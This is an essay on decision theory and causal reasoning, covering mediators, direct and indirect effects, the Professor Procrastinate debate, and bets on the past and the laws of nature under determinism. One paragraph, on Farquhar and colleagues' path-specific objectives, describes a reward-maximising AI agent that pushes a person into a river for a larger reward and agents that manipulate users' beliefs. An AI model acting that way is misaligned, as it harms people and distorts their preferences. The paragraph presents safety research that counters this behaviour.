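Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman's risk is 1 in 1,000 if she neither takes the pill nor becomes pregnant. The pill adds 2 per 1,000 and pregnancy adds 6. She has an even chance of becoming pregnant without the pill and no chance with it. If pregnancy responds to her choice, her risks per 1,000 are:

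- Pill: 1 + 2 = 3
- No pill: 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4

If she instead holds pregnancy fixed at "no" for both options, the risk is still 3 with the pill but only 1 without it. The pill therefore looks three times as dangerous as going without it, although it looks safer in the other comparison.

A woman choosing between the pill and no contraception should compare 3 with 4, because those are the risks she would run. The comparison of 3 with 1 applies to a woman who will prevent pregnancy by other means whether or not she takes the pill. More generally, if p is a woman's chance of becoming pregnant without the pill, her risk without it is 1 + 6p, so the pill is safer for her only if p is above one third. If she relies on another method that fails 10% of the time, her risk without the pill is 1.6, and she should avoid the pill if thrombosis is all that matters to her.

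If she has not yet decided whether to use another method, she should list it as a separate option. She then has three options, with risks of 3 for the pill, 1 for a fully reliable alternative and 4 for nothing. She no longer needs to clamp pregnancy at "no", because one of her options already includes the method that would prevent it.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Researchers have separate names for these comparisons. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), every notion of a direct effect concerns how changing the cause would affect the outcome if the mediator "remained unchanged". The notions differ in what "unchanged" means.

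Let x₁ be the option under consideration and x₀ the alternative to it. Y(x) is the outcome if surgery sets the act to x, and Y(x, z) is the outcome if surgery also sets the mediator to z. Z(x) is the value the mediator would take by itself if the act were x. In Pearl's definitions, E stands for the average over the population:

- Total effect: E[Y(x₁)] − E[Y(x₀)]
- Controlled direct effect at z: E[Y(x₁, z)] − E[Y(x₀, z)]
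- Natural direct effect: E[Y(x₁, Z(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀)]
- Natural indirect effect: E[Y(x₀, Z(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀)]

The controlled direct effect sets the mediator to the same value for everybody. The natural direct effect leaves each person's mediator at the value it would have had under the alternative. In the pill example, all the women take the pill and half still become pregnant. Their average risk is 1 + 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 6, which is 2 more than without the pill. For the natural indirect effect, nobody takes the pill and nobody becomes pregnant, so the risk falls from 4 to 1.

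These two natural effects, +2 and −3, add up to the total effect of −1. They need not do so if the pill and pregnancy interact. Suppose the combination adds a further 4 per 1,000:

| Change in risk per 1,000 | Without interaction | With interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | −1 | −1 |
| Controlled direct effect, not pregnant | +2 | +2 |
| Controlled direct effect, pregnant | +2 | +6 |
| Natural direct effect | +2 | +4 |
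| Natural indirect effect | −3 | −3 |

The natural direct effect is now an average of the two controlled effects, weighted by how common pregnancy is without the pill: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4. Adding the natural effects gives +1, so a woman who relied on the sum would think the pill raises her risk when it lowers it. Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the *reverse* change, from x₁ to x₀. If a woman on the pill had the same chance of pregnancy as she would without it, her average risk would rise from 3 to 8. Subtracting this increase of 5 from the natural direct effect of 4 gives the correct total of −1.

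Pearl explains the use of each effect with another example. A drug causes headaches, so patients who take it also take more aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. A health official deciding whether to offer the drug, given how people now use aspirin, needs the total effect. A doctor deciding whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment should compare the drug's controlled direct effects with and without aspirin. A manufacturer that could remove the headache needs the natural direct effect to predict whether the drug would still work, since patients would go on taking aspirin for other reasons.

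These effects can differ for a single person. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if he is treated, because the drug gives him a headache, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug cures him, so its total effect is positive. Its natural direct effect is zero, because without the headache he would take no aspirin and the drug would not work. If aspirin alone does nothing for him, the natural indirect effect is zero too.

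### When to hold a mediator fixed

These cases suggest that a decision maker should let a mediator vary with her act unless something will hold it fixed whichever option she takes. If her act will only partly affect the mediator, she should use the probabilities of its values under each option.

Some options cut a causal path without setting any variable in the graph. The manufacturer's improved drug would no longer cause headaches, though people would still get them for other reasons. Likewise, a firm that conceals a decision from a competitor prevents the competitor from reacting to it. Pearl notes that one could add variables to represent such options, but the natural effects make this unnecessary.

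The rule is for people choosing between options, and others may have good reasons to clamp. A scientist may care more about the pill's direct effect because, as Pearl explains, it reflects a stable biological relationship, while the total effect depends on marital status and anything else that affects the chance of pregnancy. In discrimination cases, courts care which causal path an influence takes. Pearl quotes a 1996 ruling on whether an employer would have acted differently if the employee had been of another race "and everything else had been the same". An employer who rejects people because of their race can't defend himself by showing that another effect of race cancels this out.

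Direct effects are also hard to measure. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, warn that the most common method, adjusting for the mediator, can be biased. As an invented example, suppose the pill prevents all pregnancies and adds 2 per 1,000 to every woman's risk of thrombosis, from a baseline of 1. Half of all women have a trait that prevents pregnancy and adds 4 to their risk, and the other half would all become pregnant without the pill. A researcher compares only women who did not become pregnant. Those not on the pill all have the trait, so their risk is 1 + 4 = 5. Only half of those on the pill have it, so their average risk is 1 + 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 5. The pill therefore seems to have no direct effect. The comparison is biased because the researcher selected women by whether they became pregnant instead of clamping pregnancy,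 and among women not on the pill, avoiding pregnancy is evidence of the trait.

An experimenter who could set both pill use and pregnancy would avoid this mistake and find the controlled direct effect. Natural effects are harder to find because they combine values from two incompatible situations. Y(x₁, Z(x₀)) is the outcome for a woman who takes the pill but whose pregnancy status is what it would have been without it. Observing this outcome directly would require seeing one person under both treatments, as with the untreated patient who was still ill. Robins and Greenland show that randomizing the exposure does not by itself separate direct from indirect effects, even in a crossover trial, where each person receives both treatments in turn.

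Researchers can still calculate natural effects with further assumptions. The figures above assume that women who would become pregnant without the pill are otherwise as prone to thrombosis as other women. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) also requires an explanation of how someone could carry out the intervention in practice. For example, a chemist might make a pill that had the same effect on the blood but did not prevent pregnancy. Without the interaction, women who took it would have a risk of 6 per 1,000, as the natural direct effect predicts. If nobody can separate the pill's two effects, this figure is of no use to a woman deciding whether to take it.

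A designer may also want an agent to ignore some of the consequences of its acts. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose training AI agents to maximise only the part of an act's effect on reward that does not pass through "delicate" variables. These are variables that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a user's political beliefs. In one example, an agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching an ice cream by a short path and 1 for taking the long way round, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10. The modified agent calculates its rewards as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. In a simulated recommendation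 service, the method slowed changes in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. The preferences still changed, because users in the simulation grew more interested in whatever they saw, even if the recommendations were random. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim safety only where unintended influence is harmless. Someone must also draw the right graph and decide which variables are delicate. Designers generally can't determine path-specific effects that unfold over several steps from experiments alone, although they can calculate them in a simulation.

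### Professor Procrastinate

An agent's own later acts can also be mediators. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed the best-known case in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), developing an example that Holly Smith had published as Holly Goldman in 1978. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will ask someone else, receive mediocre comments and get a second-rate job. If she agrees but never writes them, the student will get no job. She is able to write the comments, but if she agrees, she will freely choose not to.

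Let accepting and writing be worth 10, accepting and not writing −10, and declining 0. To allow for some doubt, suppose she has a 10% chance of writing if she accepts. These numbers are invented. If she predicts her later choice, accepting is worth

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8

and she should decline. If she treats the later choice as open and plans to make the best one, accepting is worth 10.

The rule for mediators favours declining, because nothing will make her write. She should accept only if her chance of writing is above 50%. But writing is her own free act, and philosophers disagree about whether she may treat it like other mediators, such as a pregnancy or a headache.

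Under *actualism*, what a person ought to do now depends on what would happen if she did it, including what she would freely do afterwards. Procrastinate should therefore decline. Under *possibilism*, a person ought to do an act if it belongs to the best series of acts she can perform over the rest of her life. The best series open to Procrastinate begins with accepting, so she should accept. Both sides can agree that she is able to write the comments but won't. They disagree about whether "accept and write" is one of her present options.

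Participants in the debate usually assume there is a fact about what the agent would freely do. *Probabilism* offers a solution for people who think freedom requires an open future.

### Objections and replies

Possibilism can require a person to do something that will lead to the worst result. If the student's life depended on the comments, possibilism would still imply that Procrastinate should accept, even though the student would then die. Possibilists reply that she has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and a conditional obligation to decline given that she won't write.

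This reply makes the result less shocking, but it doesn't make possibilism a better guide to choice. Procrastinate has to answer the student today, and she knows she probably won't write. The conditional obligation is the one that fits her situation, and it agrees with actualism.

A related objection is that a friend who knew Procrastinate's habits would tell her to decline. The philosopher Fred Feldman answered that good advice can be false. If a child always does the opposite of what adults tell him, and lives depend on his turning right, they should tell him to turn left. This explains why a friend might tell Procrastinate to decline even if she ought to accept. Feldman's answer is less helpful when she advises herself, since she can't follow advice she regards as a useful falsehood.

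Christopher Woodard compares Procrastinate with a nervous traveller who could buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but would not board if he bought the ticket. Woodard finds it hard to believe that the traveller should ignore this when deciding whether to buy. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, replies that the traveller controls both acts, just as Procrastinate controls both of hers, so he should buy the ticket and use it. Zimmerman's reply treats the two cases alike, but the traveller will still waste his money if he buys the ticket.

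Possibilists object that actualism lets people off too easily. Procrastinate escapes a duty to help the student merely because she is disposed to behave badly. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody on either day, but actualists have to say that he should kill the one person today.

Jackson and Pargetter reply that he, like Procrastinate, has an obligation to do better. They distinguish how to evaluate options from which options to compare, and *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes their view that the options to compare depend on the question being asked. If the question is whether to accept or decline, Procrastinate should decline. If the question is which complete plan to carry out, she should accept and write. She therefore does something wrong if she declines, although accepting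 would be worse.

She can't both decline and accept, so she seems to have obligations that she can't meet together. In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter answer that she can still do everything she ought to do. If she accepted and wrote the comments, it would no longer be true that she would fail to write them after accepting, so she would no longer be obliged to decline. To defend this, they have to reject the principle that anyone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. Another problem is that, on their view, she ought to decline and also ought to accept and write, while the student needs a single answer.

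Possibilism can also be too lenient. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson describe Apathetic Andy, who can spend tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, and can give money to charity tomorrow in either case. Playing and then giving would be as good as reading and then giving, so possibilists must permit the video games. But Andy will give only if he reads Singer. He therefore has a reason to read tonight if he predicts his later choice, but not if he treats it as open.

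### What the agent can settle now

Predicting one's own acts can go too far. Smith's 1978 paper includes a driver, Jones, behind a slow truck in a tunnel. She is about to change lanes illegally without accelerating. With invented values, her options are:

| | Does not accelerate | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane | 0 | −100 |
| Changes lanes | −10 | −5 |

If Jones holds fixed that she will change lanes, she should accelerate, which improves the result from −10 to −5. If she holds fixed that she will not accelerate, she should stay in her lane, which improves it from −10 to 0. But if she follows both pieces of advice, she accelerates in her own lane and hits the truck. Smith concluded that a person should not hold fixed what she is freely doing at the moment of choice. Jones should instead compare all four combinations and stay in her lane without accelerating.

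Smith also limited an agent's options to acts she would perform if she now wanted to. Later versions of this idea, such as Douglas Portmore's securitism, allow a plan only if the agent's present intentions and attitudes could ensure that she would carry it out. If she can't secure a later act now, she can't plan on it and must instead predict whether she will do it.

The distinction matters for Procrastinate because "accept" may have more than one meaning. Suppose that if she accepts, there is a one in seven chance that she will do so with a definite plan to write, which would succeed 70% of the time. Otherwise she will accept only to get rid of the student and never write. Her overall chance of writing is still 10%, and accepting still seems to be worth −8. But if she can choose to make the plan, accepting with it is worth

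0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

so she should do that instead of declining. If even her firmest plan would leave a 10% chance of writing, she should decline.

Critics such as Timmerman and Jean-Paul Vessel object that securitism still excuses people whose faults are too deep for any present intention to overcome. Its defenders reply that a person should treat later acts beyond her present control as she would treat another person's acts. This is good advice about what to do now, but it needn't settle whether the later acts are blameworthy, because she will be the one who performs them.

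A prediction made today also does not excuse the later act. In a case based on one of Jacob Ross's, kidnappers will corrupt Sally's character through no fault of hers. Whatever she intends today, she will kill at least one person in five years, and with some intentions she will kill two. She will still be able to refrain when the time comes. Under Portmore's view, her best plan today includes killing one person, but in five years she ought to kill nobody. Ross considers this change of verdict a defect and amends the theory to avoid it. Both verdicts are useful for decision making, since today Sally should form the intention that leads to fewer deaths, and later she should not kill anyone. If Procrastinate unwisely accepts, she too faces a new choice at her desk, between writing (value 10) and not writing (value −10). Her earlier prediction gives her no reason not to write.

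## Keeping the past or keeping the laws

The surgeries so far have changed an act and held fixed everything before it. Determinism makes this harder to justify. If the universe is deterministic, its complete state at any one time and the laws of nature together determine everything that happens, including what each person does. An agent who supposes that she acts differently must then suppose that either the past or the laws were different too. In ordinary decisions it doesn't matter which she changes, because the change is too small to matter to her. But philosophers have devised bets on the past and on the laws in which changing one rather than the other reverses which act is better.

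### The conflict

*Against Counterfactual Miracles* (Dorr 2016) introduces the problem with a reader who could have blinked one more time while reading a sentence. If she had, it seems that the distant past would have been exactly the same, and that the laws would have been too. But under determinism the same past and the same laws lead to the same number of blinks, so at least one of these claims must be false.

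Causal decision theorists face the same problem when they tell an agent to hold fixed whatever she cannot influence. She can influence neither the distant past nor the laws, but together they entail her act, so holding both fixed leaves her nothing to choose. In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz explains that facts outside an agent's control can jointly imply a fact that she does control.

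*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) points out that the problem arises in any deterministic model, whether or not the real universe is deterministic. A causal model can be read as deterministic because its equations and background terms together fix the value of every variable.

### Small miracles and surgery

David Lewis proposed in 1979 that we should keep nearly all of the past and let the laws be broken. On his view, a counterfactual is true if its conclusion holds in the closest possible worlds where its supposition is true. These worlds match ours exactly until shortly before the supposed event. Then a "small miracle" (an unobtrusive violation of our laws) occurs, and afterwards they follow our laws again.

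*Causal Decision Theory is false*, by Arif Ahmed, illustrates this with Richard Nixon's washing machine. In the example, Nixon does not press the button. In the closest worlds where he does, the past is the same as in our world until a neuron fires in his brain that did not fire in ours. He then presses the button, and an hour later his clothes are ready. So supposing that he pressed it gives us no evidence about how many shirts he had worn that week.

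Surgery on a causal graph works in much the same way. It replaces one equation and holds the background terms and earlier variables fixed. Pearl described surgeries as a principled replacement for Lewis's elusive miracles.

However, surgery need not involve a miracle. A mechanic who forces a valve open overrides the rule that normally governs the valve, but she breaks no law of nature. She is a cause that the graph leaves out. Surgery conflicts with the laws only if the equations are supposed to cover everything that could affect the act, leaving no outside cause to override them.

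### Backtracking in a structural model

The alternative is to keep every equation and change the background terms. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give what they believe is the first general account of how to do this in structural models.

The simplest case has a common cause, U, with two effects, A and B. U could be a house's power supply, A a lamp and B a radio, with the equations A ← U and B ← U. All three are on, so each equals 1. Someone asks what would have happened if the lamp had been off.

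| | Power (U) | Lamp (A) | Radio (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Surgery on the lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Backtracking from the lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Surgery disconnects the lamp from the power supply, so the radio keeps playing. Backtracking leaves the lamp connected, so the lamp could be off only if the power were off, and the radio would then be silent.

Often several changes to the background would explain the supposed event. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use three equations:

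X ← U₁, Y ← X + U₂, Z ← X + Y + U₃

We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background terms U₁, U₂ and U₃ must be 1, 1 and −1. If surgery sets Y to 3, X stays at 1 and Z becomes 3. If we backtrack instead, X and U₂ must add up to 3. Raising U₂ alone leaves X at 1 and gives the same answer as surgery. Raising U₁ alone makes X equal 2 and Z equal 4. Raising each by 0.5 makes Z equal 3.5.

To choose among these answers, one needs a measure of how readily each background term could have been different. Von Kügelgen and colleagues represent this with a probability distribution, written P(u* | u), over the alternative background values u* given the actual values u. It would normally favour small changes. They then calculate in three steps:

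1. Update the probabilities of both sets of background values, using what happened and what one is supposing.
2. Discard the actual values and keep the probabilities of the alternatives.
3. Use the unchanged equations to predict everything else.

In the numerical example, they give each term a bell curve centred on its actual value. If r is the variance for U₁ divided by the variance for U₂, the expected value of Z is

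3 + r/(1 + r)

When U₁ hardly varies, r is close to zero and the answer is close to 3, as under surgery. When the two terms vary equally, the answer is 3.5, and when U₂ hardly varies, it approaches 4. The equations do not determine r, so we still have to decide which background facts to change first, which is a form of Goodman's question about which facts to keep.

Conditioning gives another answer. In this model, someone who learned only that Y = 3 would expect Z to be 4.5, because she would not use the fact that Z was 2 when Y was 2. Backtracking reduces to conditioning if the alternative background values depend only on their original probabilities and not on what actually happened.

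Backtracking also cannot distinguish a cause from a symptom. If X and Y always have the same value, X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or something else may cause both. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that all three models imply the same backtracking counterfactuals. This makes backtracking risky for decisions. In the smoking-gene case, an agent who backtracks from abstaining raises the probability that she lacks the gene, so she is wrongly reassured by abstaining, just as an agent who conditions on it would be.

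Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore do not recommend backtracking for every purpose. It suits diagnosis, where the question is what must have been different for a result to be different. Surgery is usually better for planning a change. For example, an applicant whose bank says she would get a loan if she earned $5,000 more should work out how the extra income would affect her savings, not what kind of person would have earned it.

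### When people backtrack

Experiments suggest that people sometimes keep the past fixed and sometimes backtrack. Von Kügelgen and colleagues report that Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado found in 2013 that participants were more likely to backtrack when asked explicitly about the causes of a supposed event, and that most did not backtrack when asked directly about its effects. Lance Rips and Brian Edwards, also in 2013, found that people use the context, the exact wording and how deterministic the mechanism is to infer how the supposed event most likely came about. Another group suggested in 2014 that people prefer to backtrack exactly when doing so makes the counterfactual true.

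In 2015 Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp proposed a model of these judgements. Each background term keeps its actual value with probability s, which they call its stability. Otherwise it takes a new value drawn from its original distribution.

Suppose the lamp also needs a good bulb. The power is off 20% of the time, the bulb is dead 5% of the time, and s is one half. Both are working now. The chance that the power would have been off is 0.5 × 20% = 10%, and the chance that the bulb would have been dead is 2.5%. If the lamp had been off, the chance that the power would have been off and the radio silent is therefore about 82%. If the power is usually off only 1% of the time, this falls to about 17%, because a dead bulb becomes the more likely explanation. These figures are invented, but they fit the finding that people first ask how the supposed event would have come about.

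Historians also backtrack, according to the philosopher Julian Reiss. When they ask how a war would have gone if a general had retreated, they look for likely earlier circumstances that would have led him to retreat, and do not imagine that he did so by a miracle.

An agent making a choice usually asks what effects her options would have, and most participants did not backtrack on questions of that kind. This agrees with the experiments in which people treated choices as interventions. But none of these results shows which method is right when an agent's payoff depends directly on the past.

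### A bet on the past

Ahmed's example in *Causal Decision Theory is false* has this kind of payoff. Billy offers Suzie two bets on P, and she must take one. P is the proposition that the state of the world long ago, together with the actual laws, determines that she now takes Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Suzie believes in determinism. She also believes she is free, at least in the sense that she can sensibly ask which bet to take.

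She cannot influence the distant past. If p is her probability for P, and she leaves it alone when she compares the bets, their values are:

- Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever p is, so CDT recommends it. But P is true if she takes Bet 2 and false if she takes Bet 1. She therefore knows before she chooses that she will lose $1 if she takes Bet 1 and win $1 if she takes Bet 2.

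P concerns the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC. Because it also refers to the *actual* laws, its truth in any other possible world depends only on what that world was like on that day. A small miracle just before Suzie's choice would come far too late to change whether P is true. If P is true, it would still have been true had she taken Bet 1, and she would have won $10. Winning would have required a breach of the actual laws, so Ahmed says Bet 1 amounts to a bet at 10 to 1 that the laws will be broken. A bookmaker could take $1 from everyone who accepts it, as often as they like.

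One might object that the table is misleading because Suzie can never win $10 or lose $10. Without those outcomes, CDT favours Bet 2. Ahmed answers that causal decision theorists are not entitled to leave them out. Before she decides, Suzie assigns some probability to P, and she is certain that her choice would not affect whether P is true. The causal formula therefore gives some weight to winning $10 with Bet 1.

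A second objection is that Suzie's choice does influence the distant past. Some philosophers define causes as things an agent could use to control other things, and on that definition her choice may count as a cause of P. Ahmed finds this hard to believe, since it would mean that under determinism everything anyone does has effects millions of years earlier. But he accepts that it would rescue CDT.

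The bet has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, in which many philosophers still take both boxes. Ahmed thinks his example is more damaging to causal decision theory. Everyone he tried it on, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. This is informal evidence, but the people he asked included causal decision theorists, who insisted that their theory does not really recommend Bet 1. The example also requires no supernatural predictor, only a belief in determinism, which plenty of sensible people hold.

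Giving up determinism does not remove the problem either. Suppose that the laws make it 80% likely that some past condition, Q, holds if Suzie takes the second of two new bets, and 20% likely if she takes the first. The first pays $3 if Q holds and loses $1 otherwise. The second pays $1 if Q holds and loses $3 otherwise. The first bet is better by $2 whether or not Q holds, so CDT recommends it. But on average it loses

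0.2 × $3 − 0.8 × $1 = −$0.20

while the second bet gains $0.20.

Ahmed compares the mistake he sees here to a bad bet on tennis. Someone about to bet on a clay-court match between Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal learns from an oracle that Federer will win 95% of their future matches, but that Nadal will win all those on clay. Backing Federer because of his better overall record would be a mistake. Ahmed thinks CDT similarly judges Bet 1 by how it does across a range of possible worlds, although Suzie knows it loses in the actual one. Causal decision theorists can reply that comparing options always requires considering non-actual worlds, since at most one option is ever taken. The question is which of those worlds Suzie should consider.

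### A bet on the laws

Ahmed's companion case is a more direct problem for Lewis's small miracles. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren, 2021) discusses a version in which a scientist is finishing a paper about whether a deterministic system of laws, L, governs the universe. The evidence for L is excellent, and she cares only about being right. In her conclusion she can either endorse L or deny it, and she should obviously endorse it.

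She gets a different answer if she evaluates her options using small miracles. Suppose that L is true and that she will endorse it. The past and L together lead her to endorse it, so if she had denied it, L would have been violated. L would then have been false, and her denial would have been correct. Now suppose that L is true and that she will deny it. By the same reasoning, L would have been false if she had endorsed it, so she would have been wrong either way.

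Say that she is 99% sure of L, that her probability of endorsing it is e whether or not it is true, and that being right is worth 1. Assume too that if L is false, it would still have been false had she written the other conclusion. The values are:

- Endorse L: 0.99e
- Deny L: 0.99e + 0.01

Denying L is slightly better, however strong the evidence for L, as long as she is not completely certain of it. Williamson and Sandgren's more general argument does not assume that she is uncertain. It shows that whenever she would win by endorsing L, she would also win by denying it, so denial is always at least as good.

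In this case, the natural remedy is to hold the laws fixed. But an agent who holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary can no longer use the argument for Bet 1 in the bet on the past, because that argument assumes that the distant past would have been the same whichever bet she took.

### Elga's proof

*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) proves that this conflict affects a wide range of theories. It considers every theory on which an option's value is the average value of the possibilities in which the agent takes it, weighted by her probabilities for them on the supposition that she takes it. These include EDT and most versions of CDT.

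His proof uses two problems with the same probabilities but different payoffs. D is the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold, and the agent thinks D is more likely than not. H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with those laws, entails that she now raises her hand.

In the first problem, she endorses D by raising her hand and denies D by keeping it down. She wants only to be right, so it seems she should raise her hand. In the second, she receives a large prize if H is true and a small bonus if she keeps her hand down. She can't influence H, so by the usual argument for taking both boxes, she should keep her hand down.

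The table gives names to her probabilities on each supposition:

| | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros mark impossible combinations. If H and D are both true, for instance, she cannot keep her hand down.

To recommend raising her hand in the first problem, a theory must make D more likely if she raises it than D's falsity is if she keeps it down, so a must be greater than d + f. To recommend keeping it down in the second problem, however large the prize and however small the bonus, the theory must not let raising her hand make H more likely. So a + b can be at most d. Together these requirements give

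a > d + f ≥ d ≥ a + b ≥ a

which is impossible, because a cannot be greater than itself.

Elga also shows that no theory of this kind can keep the probabilities of both H and D fixed if D is more likely than not. It can if D is less likely. For example, suppose D has a probability of 40% and H a probability of 50%. Setting a, b and c to 40%, 10% and 50%, and d, e and f to 50%, 40% and 10%, keeps both probabilities the same whichever option she considers. Keeping the past fixed therefore conflicts with keeping the laws fixed only when an agent gives a particular set of deterministic laws a high enough probability.

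Elga, who favours CDT, sees viable ways to reject either verdict or to abandon theories of this kind. He finds all three assumptions so appealing that he wishes he did not have to choose.

### Keeping both by allowing impossibilities

Surgery on a graph gives both of the verdicts that Elga wants. Suppose the agent's graph includes variables for H and D, with an arrow from each to her act. Surgery on the act leaves both variables unchanged, so she endorses D in the first problem and keeps her hand down in the second. The proof doesn't apply to surgery because surgery gives some probability to combinations that the table marks as impossible, such as H and D both being true while she keeps her hand down.

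Williamson and Sandgren defend a similar approach without graphs. Following the philosopher Daniel Nolan, they let an agent consider impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws are as they actually are but she does something that this past and these laws rule out. The scientist can then suppose that she denies L while L remains true, in which case her denial is a mistake. Her values for endorsing and denying L become 0.99 and 0.01.

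Impossible worlds raise the same worry as supposing that a decision procedure has a different output. If such a world contains one contradiction, perhaps anything could happen in it. Williamson and Sandgren reply that the closest impossible worlds contain as few impossibilities as they can. In these worlds, the scientist's alternative act conflicts with the past and the laws, but after that everything proceeds as normally as possible. Schwarz tentatively suggested something of this kind in 2014 but was uneasy about it, partly because it is unclear what value to give a contradictory outcome.

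Williamson and Sandgren also offer a solution without impossible worlds. They suggest that the scientist is betting on whether L is true in the *actual* world. If it is, this remains a fact about the actual world even when she supposes that she writes something else. A critic could insist that the bet concerns whether L would be true in whatever world resulted from her choice. Williamson and Sandgren answer that such a bet may not be a genuine decision, because the way her acts affect the outcome would depend on how she acts. They also doubt that anyone cares about such a bet.

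Gallow's account of counterfactuals has the same aim. Gallow wants to accept that, if someone had chosen differently, the laws would not have been violated and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. The account also explains why Lucky would have won Morgenbesser's bet.

None of this helps Suzie, because if she keeps both the past and the laws, she still gives some weight to winning $10 with Bet 1, although she knows she cannot win it.

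### Leaving out outcomes that would break the laws

In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) therefore add a restriction, which they call Selective Causal Decision Theory. The agent first sets aside every outcome that she knows would require violating the laws. For each act, she then rescales the probabilities of the remaining outcomes so that they add up to one, and calculates the act's value as before.

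For Suzie, the only outcomes left are losing $1 with Bet 1 and winning $1 with Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2. In another example, Simone is 99% sure of a proposition about the past. If she bets on it, she wins a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she knows that the proposition, if true, determines that she will not bet. Ordinary CDT values the bet at about $9,900. Under the selective theory, the bet is worth −$10 because she can never win the car, so she should refuse it.

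The selective theory still recommends taking both boxes in the standard version of Newcomb's problem, because the predictor is only 99% accurate and the agent does not know of any outcome that would break the laws.

Ahmed claims that any theory that deserves to be called causal must give some weight to these outcomes. Sandgren and Williamson answer that an agent may first decide which outcomes to consider, and then compare her acts by what they would cause. One might also suspect that their theory is a form of EDT, because it leaves out outcomes that the act is evidence against. They reply that it leaves out Suzie's winning $10 with Bet 1 because she knows that the actual laws rule it out, which makes trying futile, and that it still counts outcomes that are merely unlikely.

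This makes the verdict sensitive to tiny differences in confidence. Suppose that P matches Suzie's choice only 99% of the time. No outcome is then certain to break the laws, and if only certainty justifies leaving an outcome out, she should switch to Bet 1. On average it would lose her

0.01 × $10 − 0.99 × $1 = −$0.89

while Bet 2 would gain her $0.89. Sandgren and Williamson consider setting a lower threshold, such as 99% confidence, but then a small drop below the threshold has the same effect. They don't settle what she should do. Someone who takes both boxes against a 99% predictor can accept the switch, since he already thinks that such averages are a poor guide to choice. But he then has to explain why the last 1% matters so much.

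Boris Kment's proposal, as Elga describes it, is similar. To evaluate an option, the agent first conditions on the claim that choosing it is compatible with every truth she cannot influence. This implies that P is false when she evaluates Bet 1 and true when she evaluates Bet 2, so Suzie again takes Bet 2.

### Denying that there is a decision

James Joyce thinks that Suzie does not face a genuine choice between the bets. He accepts that people can make real choices in a deterministic world, provided that they do not describe their circumstances in enough detail to settle what they will do. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can consider "rain" and "no rain", and need not consider "rain, and the laws determine that I take my umbrella". Suzie cannot leave out that kind of detail, because her winnings depend on what the past determines her to do. Joyce says that she is engaged in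 "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one".

Sandgren and Williamson object that caring about a fact should not turn a choice into something else. Suzie does not know which bet she will take, and can deliberate about it just as she would about an umbrella. They also think that people in her position need advice. In one example there are three possible pasts, and two of them determine the first bet:

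| | Past 1 (determines the second bet) | Past 2 (determines the first bet) | Past 3 (determines the first bet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | 0 | −100 | 200 |
| Second bet | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Barbara is practically certain of past 2 and Ian of past 3. Sandgren and Williamson say Barbara should take the second bet and Ian the first. If neither faces a decision, their beliefs about the past don't affect what they should do.

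Another example is harder for Joyce, because each past rules out only one of three options and leaves a real choice between the other two. The first option pays 100 only if past 1 is true, but past 1 rules that option out. Each of the other two pays 10 whenever the past allows the agent to take it. If she considers the three pasts equally likely, ordinary CDT values the first option at about 33 and each of the others at about 7. But anyone who takes the first option gets nothing, while anyone who takes either of the others gets 10. Sandgren and Williamson's restriction gives the sensible answer, which is to take one of the other two, and it is hard to see how Joyce could reach that answer by calling the case a non-decision.

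Elga adapts an argument from Toby Solomon, which suggests that a cleverer description of the circumstances would not avoid the problem. Any suitable description should leave the past and the laws independent of the choice. Elga's calculation shows that no set of probabilities does this once D is more likely than not, unless it allows impossible combinations.

### Letting the past vary

Dorr rejects miracles altogether. On his view, if the reader had blinked again, the laws would still have held and history would have been different all the way back. In typical cases, though, it would have differed "only *very slightly*" until shortly before the blink. Atoms would have been in minutely different positions, but the events in history books would have been the same, so people can still rely on almost everything they know about the past.

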